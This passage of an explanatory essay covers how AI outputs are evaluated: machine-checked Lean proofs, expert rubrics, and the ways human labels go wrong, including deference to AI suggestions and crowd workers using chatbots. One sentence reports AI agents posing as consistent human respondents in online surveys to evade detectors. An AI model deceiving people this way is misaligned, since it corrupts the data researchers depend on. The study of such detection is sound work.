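Some AI outputs have too few qualified reviewers, and a larger budget does not fix that. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that three were withdrawn over a sign error. If two specialists each spent 20 hours on every manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour that would cost $2.9 million, a small sum for a large AI company. But only a few people may know a given problem well enough to check a new proof of it, and they have other work to do.

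The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. The program rejects the proof if any step fails, so a sign error that invalidates a step can't get through, however long the proof is. No specialist has to read the proof to know that it is correct.

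People still have to read the theorem's statement, because Lean checks only what the code states. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one intended. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but it still requires someone who knows the subject. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or interesting, or whether the author credits earlier work.

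Outside that 45%, roughly 400 manuscripts had no such code. Some may soon not need a human referee, since AI systems can also translate existing proofs into checkable form. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

Outside mathematics, a program can often check part of the work:

| Output | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
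|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the formal statement matches the problem |
| Software | Whether it passes a set of tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| Airline rebooking by an agent | Whether the database ends in the stored correct state | What the correct state is, and whether the agent treated the customer properly |
| Floor plan | Whether its dimensions match the measurements | Whether a client would accept the design |
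| Health advice | Whether certain facts are right | Whether the advice suits this patient |

Such a check works when someone can state in advance exactly what counts as correct. It is then cheap enough to run on every output, which removes both the judge's bias and the error from labelling only a sample. When nobody can fully define success, as with the floor plan or the health advice, the team still has to pay experts.

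Ease of grading also influences which tasks researchers choose to test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, list the preference for easily graded tasks among the reasons benchmark scores can differ from performance in real jobs. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, tested models on tasks its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Evaluating the models on these tasks took more work than most standard benchmarks require.

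### Writing the standard once

Experts can reduce these costs by writing a rubric for each task instead of reading every output. A rubric lists what a good output contains, for example that the answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. A language model can then check each new answer against the rubric.

HealthBench, a medical test from 2025, uses this method on a large scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations. The conversations cover seven themes, and the rubrics assess answers on five aspects of quality. A harder subset of 1,000 conversations makes it easier to see where models fail.

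Rubrics can cost much less than direct grading when researchers test many versions of a model. Suppose an expert on $100 an hour needs an hour to write the rubric for a task. Rubrics for 1,000 tasks cost $100,000, as much as having three experts grade one version in the earlier example. Over 20 versions, direct grading costs $2 million, while the rubrics still cost $100,000, or $5,000 per version, plus the fees for running the automated grader. The same rubrics can score models that did not exist when the experts wrote them, so physicians don't have to read every new answer. On HealthBench, average scores of the leading models doubled within a year, and the small model GPT-4.1 nano outperformed the older GPT-4o at a twenty-fifth of the cost.

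But the physicians' expertise supports only the criteria. The automated grader decides whether a particular answer meets them, and its decisions can be biased. If the grader is lenient about vague wording, for instance, models that write vaguely will score too high until someone compares its decisions with an expert's.

The criteria can also be incomplete, because an expert writes a rubric with certain mistakes in mind and a later model may make others. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each freelance project, but these often failed to capture whether the work was done. A design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, so the researchers asked evaluators for an overall verdict instead.

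Averaging over the criteria can also hide serious failures. A memo that meets nine of ten criteria but recommends the wrong decision scores 90%, even though it is useless. On HealthBench, average scores had doubled, but performance dropped by a third in the worst case, and models were still unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for missing information.

Epoch AI's tests also show that a rubric score can greatly overstate how much acceptable work a model can do. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the organisation's rubrics, but that does not mean they could do 65% of the staff's tasks. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

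A team can keep most of the savings and still detect many of these problems by having experts check a small random sample of outputs from each version. If one expert spends 20 minutes on each of 200 outputs, the sample costs about $6,700. If an automated grader as accurate as the running example's judge then scores another 800 outputs, the corrected score has a margin of error of 5.6 points, compared with 3.0 points for the $100,000 evaluation.

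The question the experts answer determines which errors the correction fixes. If they apply the same rubric as the automated grader, the correction fixes only the grader's mistakes in applying it, and any gaps in the rubric still affect the corrected score. If they instead judge whether the whole output is acceptable, as a client would, the correction also accounts for those gaps. But the grader's verdicts will then probably correlate less with the experts' labels, so the team will need more labels for the same precision.

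## When the human labels are wrong or contested, 2023 to 2026

Every correction moves the judge's score towards the average label the annotators would give. If the annotators make mistakes, the corrected score includes those mistakes. Buying more labels makes the score more precise but does not remove the error.

A label can be wrong only by some better standard, such as a proof, a patient's later diagnosis or the verdict of a specialist with unlimited time. Let the true score θ now be the share of outputs that are good by that standard. Suppose the annotators pass a share a of the good outputs and fail a share b of the bad ones. Their average label then has the same form as the judge's pass rate in Lee and colleagues' derivation:

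average human label = θ × a + (1 − θ) × (1 − b).

PPI is unbiased only relative to the human labels, so it converges to this average whatever the tuning weight. The Rogan–Gladen estimator does too if its error rates come from the same random sample.

Take a system with a true score of 95%, and annotators who pass 93% of good outputs and fail 80% of bad ones. The corrected estimate converges to

0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.8835 + 0.0100 = 0.8935,

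or about 89%. With 200 human labels and no judge, the interval is typically 89.4% plus or minus 4.3 points. With 20,000 labels it is plus or minus 0.4 points, and 95% is far outside it.

Even a perfect judge looks bad against these labels. For 10,000 outputs, the two would compare as follows:

| | Annotators pass | Annotators fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes (all good) | 8,835 | 665 | 9,500 |
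| Judge fails (all bad) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 8,935 | 1,065 | 10,000 |

The judge appears to have a specificity of 38% (400/1,065) and to overrate the system by 5.65 points. A team that trusted the annotators would wrongly subtract those points from a correct score.

These annotators overrate weak systems and underrate strong ones. They would give a system with 60% accuracy a score of 63.8%, and no system could score above 93%. An improvement in accuracy from 95% to 99% would raise the score by 2.9 points instead of 4. Taking the majority vote of three annotators would give the system with 95% accuracy a score of 94.2%, but only if the annotators erred independently.

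### Confident wording

Annotators' error rates can also depend on how an answer is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers then marked factual errors and other faults, and the researchers labelled 300 examples for each kind of fault themselves. The workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded confident. They marked more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in cautious answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledged that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

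First impressions seemed to affect the labels too. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer written for a different request, the workers marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

This matters most when a new version of a system changes its tone. Suppose that 70% of each version's answers are good, but annotators catch 80% of the bad answers from the cautious version and only 60% from the confident one. They would label 71.1% of the cautious version's answers good and 77.1% of the confident version's. A judge that ignored tone would correctly report a tie, but correcting it with these labels would give the confident version a six-point lead.

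### Labels made with AI suggestions

Later experiments tested a more direct influence on annotators by showing them a model's answer before they gave their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. The main dataset had 200 excerpts and 20 possible tags. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

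Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers saw GPT-4's proposals, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed the tags. As a result, GPT-4's measured F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags were the same in both cases. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of GPT-4's tags that were right with the share of the right tags it found.

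The suggestions saved no time, but workers who saw them generally felt more confident. They also agreed more. With the suggested tags already highlighted, all five workers chose 38% of GPT-4's tags, up from 8%. If annotators all saw the same suggestion, high agreement among them is therefore weak evidence that the labels are good.

Some of the change may have been real improvement, since a person choosing among 20 tags can overlook one that applies. The tag for basing vaccine decisions on data went from 4 excerpts to 19, but Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard for judging which count was more accurate.

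Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did have a second standard. Fifty-one high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI classifier, four weeks apart. Measured against the labels in the public collection that supplied the images, their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help. But the classifier was trained on labels from the same collection and could have learned their errors. A student who accepted such an error would be counted as correct.

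A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images without seeing the original labels. They found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to label either way. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The help may still have been useful. It raised the odds of a correct answer by 16%, compared with 23% under the original labels, and a test on 27 images has less power than one on 50. The students' score of 78.4% is also barely above the 77.8% they would have got by calling all 27 images positive. Better evidence against the original result is that most of the gain had come from the uncertain images, and that it lost statistical significance both when Baltay and colleagues counted those images as positive and when they counted them as negative.

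Measurements of how much people defer to AI also depend on the reference labels. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, counts a case as automation bias if a person's first estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person's final answer was wrong too. Researchers can count these cases only if they know when the AI was wrong. In the knee study, even the direction of the students' remaining over-reliance depended on how the researchers treated the uncertain images.

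For a team correcting a judge, the damage is easy to calculate. If annotators copy the judge's verdict on a random share d of outputs and label the rest correctly, they measure only (1 − d) of the judge bias. The corrected estimate is then

true score + d × judge bias.

In the running example, the true score is 60% and the judge's bias is 6 points. If annotators copy half of the judge's verdicts, the estimate is 63%. The plain PPI interval shrinks from ±5.9 to ±4.2 points, because the judge seems to make half as many errors.

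Some evaluation tools ask people to review a judge's labels. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers the judge's candidate labels and uses the reviewed labels as the reference for checking judges. To limit automation bias, reviewers have to select a label themselves instead of approving or rejecting the judge's. That is probably not enough for subjective questions. In two of Schroeder and colleagues' conditions, workers saw GPT-4's suggestions only as text and had to select every tag themselves, but they still mostly chose tags GPT-4 had suggested.

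Not every study finds that suggestions affect annotators' labels. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), AI suggestions left the overall variety of labels for 30 videos almost unchanged, but the pilot had only 18 annotators, too few to rule out subtle shifts. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that naming a likely object biased annotators' labels on some image datasets but not on others. The researchers measured this bias by collecting a small set of labels without the suggestion, then made an adjustment that reduced it by up to about 50%.

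A team could likewise use PPI to correct assisted labels with unassisted ones, but it is simpler to have people label the calibration sample before they see any verdict.

### Annotators who use language models themselves

Hiding the judge's verdict from annotators doesn't help if they ask a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each for summaries of medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against the workers' keystrokes. The classifier flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%), depending on how strict they made it. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated a rate of about 30% and found that measures such as asking workers not to use language models and disabling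 copy and paste cut it by about half.

By 2025 the rate of suspected language-model use depended heavily on where researchers recruited people. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They suspected people of using a language model if they copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, with 95% Wilson intervals of about 3% to 19% and 71% to 92%, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

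Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI and detected no use among them, though without the request they suspected only four people. On Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell when copy and paste were blocked but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

All of these figures come from tasks in which people write text, but most labels are clicks, which have no style to recognise and require no pasting. One result suggests that carelessness may be as big a problem for labels as copying. Only 67.4% of the suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 90.9% of the others. All three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users had probably clicked an answer themselves without reading.

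Annotators who copy from a chatbot pull the average label towards that chatbot's answers. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the judge, correcting the judge with these labels won't remove those mistakes. Annotators who click at random pull a pass rate towards 50%. If a tenth of the labels are random for a system with a true pass rate of 95%, the measured pass rate falls to 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

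Researchers often can't tell how much of their own crowdsourced data was written by language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, and 44 had noticed answers written by language models. The other 56 may have had good safeguards, or they may have missed such answers. About one in seven of the 44 kept the answers without treating them differently. Detection is also getting harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against AI agents that posed as the same consistent respondent throughout a survey. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour worked better.

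### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

For some questions, no better standard exists. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study questions that a single rater could reasonably answer in several ways. "Is this comment toxic?" is one if the instructions don't define toxicity or the rater lacks context. Most evaluations use forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a response set, where the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable.

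Forcing raters to choose one label loses information when they find more than one reasonable. Suppose half the raters call a comment toxic. Perhaps half find it clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, or perhaps all of them find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. A moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least 80% of raters could reasonably call toxic should keep it in the first case and remove it in the second, but the forced-choice labels are the same in both. Guerdan and colleagues proved that the set of answers raters find reasonable can't be determined from forced choices unless the task tells raters what to do when several answers are reasonable, such as to choose "maybe".

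Judges differ in how they make such choices. When rating the fluency of summaries, some judges that picked "not fluent" would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, and others 53%. A judge can therefore disagree with people's forced choices while finding the same answers reasonable. In tests on 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected by its agreement with forced-choice labels could perform up to 31% worse than one selected with response sets. On toxicity, the best judge ranked second to last by forced choice.

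The datasets contained no response sets from people, so the researchers simulated them under a range of assumptions. The 31% is therefore a worst case among those assumptions, not a measurement of how human raters behave. The remedy in the simulations was to collect both kinds of rating for 100 outputs, which was enough to choose judges almost as well as complete response sets did.

A "maybe" option also makes the uncertainty visible in the final score. The panel in the knee study called 21 of the 50 images positive, 6 negative and 23 uncertain. The share of arthritic knees could therefore be anything from 42% to 88%, compared with exactly 50% under the original labels.

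When people disagree because they have different preferences, a majority vote can hide the disagreement. Suppose 60% of users like every answer from system A, while system B gives 60% of its answers to everyone's satisfaction and 40% to no one's:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 60% | 60% |
| Answers that most users like | 100% | 60% |
| Answers that everyone likes | 0% | 60% |

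One label per answer, each from a randomly chosen user, is enough to estimate both systems' average approval correctly, and PPI can make that estimate more precise. But showing that the systems are different requires several labels for the same answer.

A team that keeps the full distribution of labels can compare it with the judge's. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over the possible labels, where p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the share of the judge's repeated verdicts with that label. If 60% of people approve of an answer, a judge that approves 55% of the time and one that approves 90% of the time both match the majority, but their divergences are 0.005 and 0.31. Where only forced-choice labels exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend Kullback–Leibler divergence over agreement rates.

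### Which reference to trust

Many researchers treat expert consensus as the reference. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used scientists' consensus to assess an AI system that rated criticisms of research papers. For one paper, the AI repeatedly called concerns about reproducibility significant when the experts found them marginal or unimportant. The case for siding with the experts is that they know the subject and can explain their verdicts. The AI's early judgements about a paper also carried over to later, separate criticisms, which is evidence against the AI that does not depend on the experts.

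Others think that strong models now label some tasks better than the people a team could hire. The best-known example is Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 result, in which ChatGPT beat crowd workers by 25 points. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites another study in which GPT-3.5 outperformed human annotators on four of five task types at about a twentieth of the cost. Earlier research is less favourable on subjective questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites findings that small changes to a prompt shifted models' labels and that models did worse on hate speech and sarcasm. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also reports that people were better with sarcasm and ambiguity. Much of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, so it may understate the abilities of current models.

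To show that a model labels better than annotators, researchers need a third set of labels to compare both against. These usually come from experts, though Gilardi and colleagues used trained students. Such a comparison can justify replacing crowd workers, but it can't show that the model is better than the experts whose labels are the standard.

Other researchers, often called perspectivists, treat disagreement among annotators as information about people instead of noise. An expert's judgment that an answer is or isn't offensive doesn't measure how many users it would offend. Perspectivists still need the annotators to be a random sample of the relevant population, and they still count careless clicks as errors.

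Whether to settle a disputed label by vote or by expert judgment depends on what the score is for. Experts should judge whether a drug dose is safe, but they have no special authority over which joke people find funny. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, doubt that human feedback can be a gold standard, because people who simply state a preference tend to reward superficial qualities. They recommend measuring how well a system's output works in a concrete task.

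### Telling a judge's errors from an annotator's

When a judge and an annotator disagree, their labels alone don't show who is wrong. In blind adjudication, a more qualified person labels the output without seeing either verdict. The knee study's three-member panel worked this way, with each member grading independently. The researchers added ten images likely to be borderline so that the panel would not treat every case as a plain yes or no. Images that all three members placed on the same side got that label automatically, and the panel discussed the rest.

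Blinding prevents deference, but it doesn't make the grading easier. Before the discussion, the panel's kappa was only 0.38 on the positive-or-negative question, and two images with identical individual grades could receive different final grades. Its members also graded more severely on average than the original readers. Baltay and colleagues therefore call the panel a competing reference, not a proven improvement.

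Adjudicators should see some of the cases on which judge and annotators agree. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the annotators wrongly pass 100. If an imperfect judge also wrongly passes 60 of those, adjudicators who review only disagreements will never find those 60. Adjudicating a random sample of all outputs avoids this, and the resulting labels can estimate the true score directly. For the 95% system, 200 correctly adjudicated labels give a margin of 3.0 points. The annotators' labels could then replace the judge's in tuned PPI, but their squared correlation with the adjudicated labels is only 0.27, so the estimate would be at most as precise as one from 272 adjudicated labels alone.

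Later outcomes provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of the output. A patient's scan a year later may confirm or refute a diagnosis. In Divekar and Majumder's product search, the live test with customers supported the human labels over the uncorrected judge. But outcomes take time to appear, and other factors also affect them. Customers may also buy more from a version of the search that shows them less relevant products.

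Tests and proofs can settle individual cases. If a program fails a valid test, or a proof checker rejects a step, an annotator who passed that program or step was wrong. A team can mix outputs with known answers into the annotators' work, measure a and b, and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the annotators themselves:

(0.8935 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.95.

This recovers the true score, but it takes many known answers. With 100 known good outputs, the margin of error on a is 5 points, and using 0.91 instead of 0.93 would raise the estimate to 97.7%. The known outputs also have to be as hard to judge as the real ones. If the mistakes in the known outputs are easier to spot, the annotators will seem more accurate than they are.
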